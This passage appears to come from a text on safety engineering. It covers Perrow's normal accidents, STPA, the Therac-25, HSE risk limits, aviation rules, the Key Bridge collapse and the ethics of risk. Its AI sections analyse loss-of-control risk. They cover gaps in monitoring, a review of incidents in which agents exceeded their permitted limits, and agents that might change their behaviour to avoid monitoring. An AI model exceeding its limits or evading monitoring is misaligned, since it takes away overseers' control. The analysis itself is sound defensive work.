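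All three tools worked. The model is hard to blame, because its job was to resolve the clash and notify people, and nobody had specified which details were private. A second email tool would not have helped, because it would have sent the same message.

Checking each component against its specification finds faulty components but can miss harmful combinations of sound ones. The number of combinations grows quickly as components are added. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

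### Perrow's two variables

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow used two variables to explain why some systems are prone to accidents that nobody foresees. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see or understand. Its opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where everyone can see which station has stopped. The second, tight coupling, means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

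| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| **Complex** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

In a nuclear plant, small faults can combine in unexpected ways faster than the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Universities also have many unexpected interactions, but people there usually have time to sort out the problems that result.

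Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Parts did fail here, as in most of his cases, but each fault was minor, and the damage came from their combination.

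Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Tight coupling requires operators to follow set procedures immediately, while complexity requires them to stop and think for themselves. He argued that an organisation cannot meet both requirements.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations do. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine work, but when trouble starts, decisions pass to whoever knows most about it, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists other habits that this research found, such as treating small irregularities as warnings and investigating failures without looking for someone to blame.

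The Berkeley researchers cite long periods of dangerous work with few accidents as evidence, while Perrow's supporters cite accidents and near misses. Scott Sagan found many near misses in the history of American nuclear weapons, a history that had looked like a success.

Neither kind of evidence settles the matter. A good record may be partly luck, and one accident cannot show that a better organisation would also have had it. Perrow's variables have no agreed scale, so people may be tempted to call a system complex after it has failed. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground when something goes wrong, so their success may owe more to slack than to good organisation.

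### Safety as control

Nancy Leveson, who tested N-version programming with Knight, offers designers more practical guidance. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, organisation or machine that gives commands to something and receives feedback from it. The system is safe as long as its controllers keep it within certain limits, called safety constraints. Controllers can fail to do this even when nothing breaks, because a command comes too late or because a controller's model of what it controls is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island, for instance, believed the relief valve was closed when it was open.

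This suits AI because an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

STAMP also suggests an answer to the dispute about organisations. Perrow worries that safeguards add complexity. Kroll and colleagues, following Leveson, reply that a new control can help if designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Inherently safe design is better because it reduces both danger and complexity.

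### Analysing a refund assistant

Leveson's method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius (2025) explains its stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Suppose an online shop wants to apply STPA to an AI assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds.

The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people involved would find unacceptable. Doshi and colleagues identify these by asking what each person values and treating the opposite as a loss. The shop values its money and customers value getting back what they are owed, so the losses are that the shop pays too much or a customer receives too little.

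The next step is to identify hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the shop has refunded more than the customer paid. Inverting it gives the safety constraint that the shop must never refund more than the customer paid.

The analysts then draw the control structure. A manager supervises the assistant, can suspend it and must approve any refund above £100. The assistant sends instructions to a payment service. For feedback, the assistant reads the order record, which the payment service updates, and the manager gets a daily summary.

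For every command in this structure, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A customer returns an item and the assistant issues no refund |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The assistant refunds an item that the shop has already refunded |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant pays before the warehouse has checked the returned item |
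| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The manager suspends the assistant but lifts the suspension before anyone has fixed the fault |

The last stage is to find causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could occur. Suppose the payment service pays refunds immediately but may take ten minutes to update the order record. A customer returns an £80 item, asks for a refund, sees no money and asks again five minutes later. The assistant checks the record, finds no refund and pays another £80. The shop has paid twice, even though the payment service met its specification and the assistant correctly followed its rule of refunding returned items that have no refund on record.

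The approval rule has a similar gap. If a customer returns three £80 items and the assistant refunds them one at a time, the shop pays out £240 without the manager's approval. The assistant could score 100 per cent on a test that gave it up-to-date records and marked each decision separately, and neither problem would show up.

Both remedies lie outside the model. The payment service could refuse to refund the same item twice, and the £100 limit could apply to the whole order. Doshi and colleagues also want separate software to check each tool call against such rules before it runs. They built a formal model of their calendar agent and had a program search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks of private data when there were no rules, but found none when the rules were in place. This is a stronger result than a good test score, but it depends on correct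 labels. If someone marks a private appointment as public, the rules will not stop the agent from sharing it.

STPA can be done with modest effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the method produces long lists of hazards without probabilities, so engineers cannot tell from it which to fix first. Two teams may also draw different control structures for the same system.

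### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Eleven went into use in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. There was never an official investigation. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a filter then weakened the resulting beam and spread it evenly. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

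The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that guarded against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Some of that software came from the Therac-6 and Therac-20, where hardware could catch its errors.

AECL analysed the new machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They gave the computer a 1 in 100 billion probability of selecting the wrong energy and did not justify the figure.

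The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. The patient felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. According to Leveson, the patient eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm.

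Seven weeks later, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, kept stopping and showing that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the proceed key four times, which was normal practice. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault but blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They modified the machine and calculated that it was now 100,000 times safer. Leveson suspects that they multiplied the switch's failure rate by those of other safeguards, as if the failures were independent. The patient died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a new hip because of the overdose, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

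In the same month, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to add more hardware interlocks and to stop allowing the machine to be restarted with a single key, according to the teaching site Computing Cases. In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped red marks on her hip. AECL replied to the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused them, citing the calculation about the switch as part of its evidence.

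On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped and displayed "MALFUNCTION 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation instead of 202. The reading was low because the beam had overloaded the dose sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient was in pain and trying to get up. He had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) but probably received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later.

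AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL telling him that it knew of no other overexposures, although it already knew about the one in Hamilton. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April.

Another patient in Tyler received an overdose in the same way that month, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) recounts. Hager and the operator then found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. It was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which a computer carries out overlapping tasks. AECL worked on a correction, but in January 1987 a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima. AECL finally added a circuit that cut off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. Leveson and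 Turner describe this circuit as an independent safety mechanism in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25's software contained errors, so it is not a pure case of an accident in which no part fails. But the Therac-20 had the same error that caused the Tyler overdoses, and nobody was hurt because its hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The error became deadly when AECL removed those interlocks for the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. The Therac-25's software was reliable in the ordinary sense, since it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

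AECL's response to the injuries is harder to excuse than the errors. Each patient's burn was evidence of how the machine behaved as a whole, but AECL rejected that evidence based on calculations about the machine's parts.

### Benchmark scores as evidence of safety

Kroll and colleagues argued in July 2026 that AI developers are repeating the mistakes behind this and other disasters. They accept that good scores on tests of bias, toxicity or alignment are necessary, but argue that these tests measure a component, and that developers who treat them as proof of safety overlook how people will use it. Boeing made a comparable mistake with the 737 MAX when it cited a subsystem's success on a military tanker as evidence that it would be safe.

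Their best example is a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, which its developers took as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions because they had received less care, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the mistake was using predicted costs to decide who needed extra care.

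The paper's argument about the limits of benchmarks is more convincing than its claims about what developers believe. It does not measure how often companies rely on benchmark scores alone, and the largest companies also monitor their agents and restrict what those agents can access. Those safeguards need the same analysis, though, because they can also interact badly.

### What STPA has found in advanced AI

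Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) attempted such an analysis in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to model a typical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They assumed the company already had access restrictions, monitoring and human review, and asked what could still go wrong.

STPA showed that the safety team might order an agent to stop only after the agent had done the damage. This could happen without any part failing, if the team recognised the danger but lost time getting approval, or if a warning sat in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends, when the company may already have adopted the code.

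They used a related method to look for gaps in published safety policies, and found that the policies named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. A third method, which studies how ordinary variation in people's work can add up, suggested that safeguards could weaken together. Staff under pressure to work faster might allow more exceptions, switch off noisy alerts and review code less carefully, which would be a common-cause failure that develops over months.

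Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these problems, because they involve the people and procedures around it. But Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they had no access to a real company's records. They have listed problems to check for but have not confirmed that the problems occur.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with hazard analysis. The paper also finds hazards in the software around the model, such as unlogged calls to the model.

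Real incidents give some support to this approach. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits, including the July 2026 break-in at another company. The chance of such an escape at any step is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. If a is 10 per cent and b is 50 per cent, e is 5 per cent, and halving either one halves e. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the surroundings allowed the forbidden action. That figure probably overstates how weak the barriers usually are, because blocked attempts seldom become public incidents. But it does show that b matters, and Bouke found that few tests of agents distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones.

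### Is AI safety a kind of safety engineering?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, not just engineering methods like these. Defining it as safety engineering applied to AI would leave out, for example, philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license large models. Funders and governments might then ignore people who could help. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has nothing comparable to harm from autonomous AI agents.

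Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote before Kroll and colleagues, and criticised the claim that engineering methods define the field, not the suggestion that AI developers should learn from engineers. The two papers agree on a good deal, including that work on bias and other social harms should count as AI safety, and Kroll and colleagues draw heavily on sociology. But Kroll and colleagues reject the study of risks from hypothetical AI, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge it by how much harm it might prevent.

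Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the better argument on that point, and users of systems methods supply some of the evidence. Carlucci and colleagues warn that their method for studying ordinary variation assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which would be false of an agent that changed its behaviour to avoid monitoring. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment. A company that used only these methods could have an excellent plan for stopping an agent without knowing whether the agent would resist. The analysis is still worth doing, because it would have found the double refund whatever the assistant's goals were.

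### The duty to examine interactions

A designer should check how the parts of a system interact as well as whether each part works. An accident is just as bad for the person harmed when every component met its specification, and that person usually could not have inspected the system. The designer could have, and is responsible at least for the interactions that a reasonable analysis would reveal. AECL had little excuse for missing the danger, since its own earlier machine had interlocks to prevent it.

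A supplier cannot know every system in which customers will use its product, but it can tell them what they need to know. The payment service can warn the shop that its records may be ten minutes out of date, and the shop's designers then have to work out what the assistant will do in those ten minutes. Reports of harm extend the duty, because the designer can then examine an interaction that nobody could have predicted.

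If Perrow is right, some interactions will escape any analysis, but the designer still chooses how complex and how tightly coupled the system will be. Perrow thought that some technologies, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep for this reason. The shop has an easier option, which is to hold every refund for an hour. That would give the records time to update and a person time to notice a problem nobody had listed.

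## How limits on acceptable risk are set

No analysis or backup removes every danger, so somebody has to decide how much may remain. Regulators can do this in several ways, which can lead to different decisions about the same design. They can set a maximum probability of death, or require every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit. They can also compare costs and benefits directly in money, or forbid certain designs however unlikely they are to fail.

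### Numerical limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, first published its figures for tolerable risk in 1988, for nuclear power stations. Sir Frank Layfield, who led a public inquiry into a proposed station, had recommended publishing them, and HSE agreed that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other hazards from work.

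| Risk of death to one person in a year | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society puts up with it for the sake of a benefit, such as jobs or electricity, and expects someone to keep it under control. The term does not mean that everyone exposed has agreed to the risk.

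To apply the limits, an engineer estimates how often an accident will happen and how likely it is to kill a particular person. That person is usually hypothetical, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest a chemical works. If the works has a serious accident once in 1,000 years, and one in 20 of those accidents would kill the child, the child's risk of being killed is 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within the limit for the public but far above 1 in a million, so the company has to look for further precautions.

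HSE justified the lower figure by comparing it with the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million adds very little to that. HSE based the upper limits on the activities that are hardest to control. Most industries meet these limits easily, and HSE admitted that they "rarely bite". In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in an accident at work in 1999/2000.

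The average risk can also be low while some people are badly protected. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords avoided paying for safety checks, and their tenants were in more danger than average. HSE took enforcement action despite the low overall figure.

Limits on individual risk also don't reflect how many people could die in a single accident. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, which treats the risk as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This figure came from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It is based on a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit other kinds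 of accident, such as a dam burst or a crush in a stadium.

HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, not to instruct companies. Industry still uses it widely, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A British company that meets the numerical limits still has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble are in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and the owner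 must prove this.

Under HSE's guidance for its inspectors, the engineer makes the comparison by starting from the present situation, listing the possible precautions, and estimating how much each would reduce the risk and what it would cost. The engineer includes lost production in the cost and subtracts any savings the precaution brings. Whether the company can afford a precaution is irrelevant, so a struggling firm may not give its workers less protection than a rich one.

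Suppose a guard for a machine costs £30,000 and would remove a 1 in 100 chance that someone dies during the machine's life. If preventing a death is worth £1 million, the guard is worth £10,000. It costs three times its benefit, so it would fail a plain comparison of costs and benefits. Under ALARP the company might well have to fit it anyway, because a cost of three times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate.

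HSE has no formula for the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. It thinks the ratio should rise with the risk, to protect the people in most danger, but a company cannot be sure in advance what ratio an inspector or a court will apply. In practice this uncertainty seldom matters, because inspectors mostly check whether a company follows recognised good practice, such as an approved code. HSE warns that a practice may be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it, and that new technology can make a higher standard practicable.

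A precaution can also move danger from one person to another. Sloping platforms fitted to scaffolding protect people in the street from falling objects, but the scaffolders who install them may fall. HSE recommends controlling both risks, and leaving the platforms out if the scaffolders would still be in more danger than the public would be without them.

ALARP can require less of an old plant than of a new one, because adding a precaution later usually costs more than designing it in, and an old plant has fewer years left for the precaution to reduce risk.

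### What a small reduction in risk is worth

The £1 million in the example is the figure that HSE used in 2001. It comes from the small amounts that people will pay for small reductions in risk. If the average person would pay £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is

£10 ÷ 0.00001 = £1,000,000

If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this £1 million the value of a statistical life, because nobody knows whose death would be prevented. They estimate how much people would pay by asking them or by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs.

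The monetary value placed on preventing a death only makes sense for small risks. Someone who would pay £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not agree to be killed for £1 million. The value can also depend on the type of death. HSE doubled it for cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid dying that way.

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a much higher value. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes rose. At the current value, a 1 in 100,000 reduction in one person's risk is worth $142. A crash barrier that prevents one death every ten years is worth $1.42 million a year, so an engineer who follows this procedure would recommend it if it cost less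 than that.

Comparing costs and benefits in this way helps a government spend a limited budget where it saves the most lives. But it sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person, so someone can be left in great danger if protecting them is expensive enough. Partly for this reason, HSE normally uses the comparison only for risks in the tolerable range, and treats the result as one consideration among several.

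### Rules that no probability can override

US regulations define a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable" and, as a separate requirement, must not result from any single failure.

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on this regulation, puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They also assumed that there were at most 100 ways in which the systems could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

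1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The result depends on the round number of 100. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, their combined probability would be ten times what the regulators intended. The FAA has kept the figure because airliners have been acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the figure as proof by itself, so a calculation of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen.

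For the second test, the engineer has to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer cannot defend a part that has no backup by calculating that it will fail once in 10 billion hours. The test has a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. The FAA also treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two pumps that the same leak could disable count as one pump.

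Like Hansson's lifeboats, the second test still protects the passengers if the estimate is wrong. But some failures fall outside both tests because designers cannot easily contain them, and other regulations cover those. One example is a burst engine rotor, like the one that cut the hydraulic lines on United Airlines Flight 232.

FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024, closed a gap in the earlier requirements. It concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. If a backup has failed unnoticed, the aircraft is one failure away from catastrophe, even though on paper it has two elements. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, or keep the time they stay hidden to a minimum, unless the system would be safe enough even with the hidden failure present. If two failures would cause a catastrophe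 and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

- adding further protection is impractical
- once the hidden failure has occurred, the chance of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one further failure have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000

Suppose a valve fails once in 10 million hours, and on 1 flight in 100 its backup has already failed without anyone knowing. Multiplying the two gives a risk of one in a billion per hour, which meets the numerical target. The design still breaks the new rule, because 1 in 100 is ten times the limit for hidden failures. Averaging over all flights hides the much greater danger to passengers on flights with no working backup.

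The limit of 1 in 1,000 was partly negotiated. The FAA had proposed it for all significant latent failures, with exceptions where it was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this could be burdensome for failures that matter only in combination with several others, and foreign regulators wanted the rule to match Europe's. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it as a requirement only where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe.

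### The Key Bridge

American bridge engineers have a numerical limit for collisions with ships. AASHTO, whose bridge specification includes the 5 per cent correction for redundancy, adopted it in 1991 after a ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980. The probability that a ship will cause a collapse should be no more than 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000, for a critical or essential bridge, and 0.001 for others. For each pier and type of ship, an engineer multiplies five quantities:

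- the number of ships that pass in a year
- the chance that a ship goes off course
- the chance that an off-course ship hits the pier
- the chance that the bridge collapses if it does
- an adjustment for anything that shields the pier

Adding up the results gives the yearly figure for the whole bridge.

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977, when the design specification did not mention ship collisions. Its designers still placed four round barriers, called dolphins, in the water and put fenders of concrete and timber around the two main piers. In 1980 a 390-foot container ship lost its steering and hit one of the main piers, Pier 17. The collision destroyed the fender but did only minor damage to the pier.

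The *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship, left Baltimore early on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the accident to a loose wire. A label wrapped around the wire had stopped it from going fully into its terminal. When the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened and cut power to the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pump. The engine shut down automatically when cooling pressure dropped, and the ship had neither steering nor propulsion.

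The crew restored power after 58 seconds by closing the breakers by hand. It would have taken 10 seconds if they had left the breakers in automatic mode. Then the power failed again, because two of the ship's generators were getting their fuel from a flushing pump, which was meant for cleaning out the pipes during maintenance. Unlike the ship's proper fuel pumps, the flushing pump had no backup and no automatic restart. It had stopped in the first blackout and stayed off, so the generators lost fuel pressure. The same pump had caused a blackout in port the day before. The ship's designers had provided redundancy, but the crew routinely bypassed it. The NTSB found that the operating company, Synergy, had failed to stop the practice on this ship and at least one other.

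The ship swung towards Pier 17, which stood only 200 feet from the edge of the channel. About a minute after the first blackout, a pilot asked for the bridge to be closed. Police officers were already at both ends because of roadworks and cleared the traffic with 48 seconds to spare. But nobody warned the seven road workers and the inspector on the bridge. The ship hit the pier at about 1.29 a.m. and much of the bridge fell. Six of the workers died, the seventh was seriously injured, and the inspector escaped unharmed. A replacement will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion and should open in late 2030.

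### A limit that nobody had to check

After the collapse, the NTSB did the AASHTO calculation using recent ship traffic. Its *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) gives a result of 0.002921 a year, or about 1 in 340. That is almost 30 times the limit for a critical bridge and nearly three times the limit for an ordinary one.

The danger may have been easy to overlook because each ship added so little to it. Large ships passed under the bridge 3,775 times in 2023, so the chance that any one passage would cause a collapse was less than 1 in a million, but over 50 years of such traffic the chance of a collapse is about 14 per cent.

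The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done the calculation. AASHTO had recommended it for existing bridges in 1991 and again in 2009, but no one could require it. The Federal Highway Administration has required new bridges to meet the standard since 1994. For older bridges, it can require only an assessment of how much traffic load they can carry. The method was known in Maryland, whose state highway agency belonged to the committee that developed the 2009 guide.

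In 2021 and 2023, inspectors found the bridge's structure satisfactory and its pier protection in place and working properly. They were probably right, but they checked the barriers only for their condition, and the barriers' size and position were wrong for ships like the *Dali*.

The NTSB then found 72 other bridges that large ships pass under and that were designed before the standard. The owners of four had recently assessed the risk and were reducing it or about to start. As of March 2025, the other 68, which are in 19 states and include the Golden Gate Bridge, had no assessment based on recent traffic. The NTSB (2025) asked the 30 owners of these bridges to find out whether the risk was above the limit, and to reduce it if so. It did not suggest that the bridges were certain to collapse.

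A limit helps a good deal when designers have to meet it, as they do for new bridges, but it did almost nothing for the Key Bridge, because the owner could exceed it for decades without knowing. A calculation might not have stopped the ship, since larger barriers are expensive and take years to build, and several of the quantities in the formula are uncertain. The NTSB claims only that, with the calculation, the owner would have known about the danger and could have looked for ways to reduce it.

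But some ways to reduce the risk are cheap. The NTSB found that the road workers might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up if someone had alerted them when the police were told to stop traffic. An owner who knew that the risk was 30 times the limit would have had a strong reason to plan for such a warning. Lawmakers could also require owners only to calculate the risk, which would cost far less than rebuilding. Even without such a law, ALARP gives owners a reason to calculate it, because an owner who has never estimated a risk will find it hard to prove that reducing it would be grossly disproportionate.

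### Four procedures, one bridge

The Key Bridge was not subject to the British or aviation rules, but applying them to it shows how much the choice of procedure matters. The table uses the NTSB's figure for the risk of collapse and assumes that anyone on the bridge would die. It also assumes, purely for illustration, that new barriers would cost $14 million a year and reduce the risk to AASHTO's limit.

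| Procedure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for a worker | 2,000 hours a year on the bridge gives a risk of 1 in 1,500 | Within the limit |
| HSE limit for the public | 500 two-minute crossings a year give about 1 in 180,000 | Within the limit |
| AASHTO limit | Collapse once in about 340 years | Almost 30 times too high |
| Costs and benefits | $14 million a year prevents an expected loss of $13.6 million | Do not build the barriers |
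| ALARP | After savings on damage, $0.6 million buys safety worth $0.24 million | Probably build them |
| No single failure | Losing one pier brings down the main span | Unacceptable at any probability |

The HSE and AASHTO limits differ because HSE's figures count only the hours that one person spends on the bridge, while AASHTO's covers every hour of the year, regardless of who is on it. HSE's criterion for 50 deaths would be harder to meet. If one collapse in ten killed that many people, the frequency of such collapses would be about 1 in 3,400 a year, above HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000.

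The price of a new bridge, taken as $4.75 billion, makes up nearly all of the expected loss in the comparison of costs and benefits. The six deaths make up less than 2 per cent. If the pilot's call had come too late and 50 people had died, the lives saved would be worth about $2 million a year instead of $0.24 million, and the barriers would be worth building. They would also be worth building if the calculation included the cost of sending 34,000 vehicles a day by other routes.

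ALARP starts from the same figures but requires more, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate. The ban on single failures requires the most, and would rule out many long bridges if applied strictly, since few could lose a main pier and stay up. It works in aviation because designers can usually provide a second pump or computer. The ban would have suited the *Dali* better than the bridge, because a designer who had to assume the flushing pump would fail could not have let two generators depend on it near a bridge pier.

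HSE combines several approaches because each goes wrong when used alone. Limits on individual risk encourage engineers to assume the worst case, which can make precautions needlessly expensive. Comparing costs and benefits allows any risk if prevention costs enough. Always requiring the best available technology would mean, in HSE's example, that furniture factories had to be as clean as those that produce medicines.

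Combining them still requires deciding which one prevails when they conflict. An owner who chose after seeing the table could justify either building the barriers or leaving them out. Regulators should therefore set the order of priority before anyone does the calculation, and specify who must do the calculation and how often.

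## What justifies exposing people to a risk

Each of these procedures reflects a different view of what people owe to those they endanger, so a regulator needs a moral reason to put one first. Suppose a planned bridge will have a million users. With one load path, each user will have a 1 in 100,000 lifetime chance of dying in a collapse. A second load path would cut that to 1 in a million. It would cost $100 million, which the owner would recover by charging each user an extra $100 in tolls over the years.

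Adding a second load path reduces the expected number of deaths from ten to one, at a cost of about $11 million per expected life saved.

Van de Poel (2025) points out in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that most traditional moral theories give little guidance on whether to expose people to a risk, because they ignore uncertainty about what will happen. A follower of Kant knows that it is wrong to use a person merely as a means to an end, but not whether it is wrong to take a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Utilitarians are an exception, because they can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability.

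### Adding up costs and benefits

Consequentialists judge a decision by its results, and utilitarians are the consequentialists who want the greatest total benefit. To decide about the bridge, utilitarians need a value of a statistical life. At the US Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million, cutting a user's risk by 9 in a million is worth about $128. This is more than $100, so they would conclude that the owner should build the second path. An analyst who used the department's 2012 figure of $9.1 million would get $82 and leave the path out.

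This view is attractive mainly because it counts everyone, including people far from the bridge. If crash barriers elsewhere could prevent a death for every $2 million spent, the same $100 million would save 50 people instead of nine. An owner who spent the money on the bridge anyway would let 41 more people die, even though nobody could identify them.

The best-known attack on such reasoning concerns the Ford Pinto, a 1970s small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a 1972 Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced to $3.5 million.

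While that case was in the courts, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had delayed safety improvements for eight years because of an internal analysis that placed a dollar value on human life. The magazine printed the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
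| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

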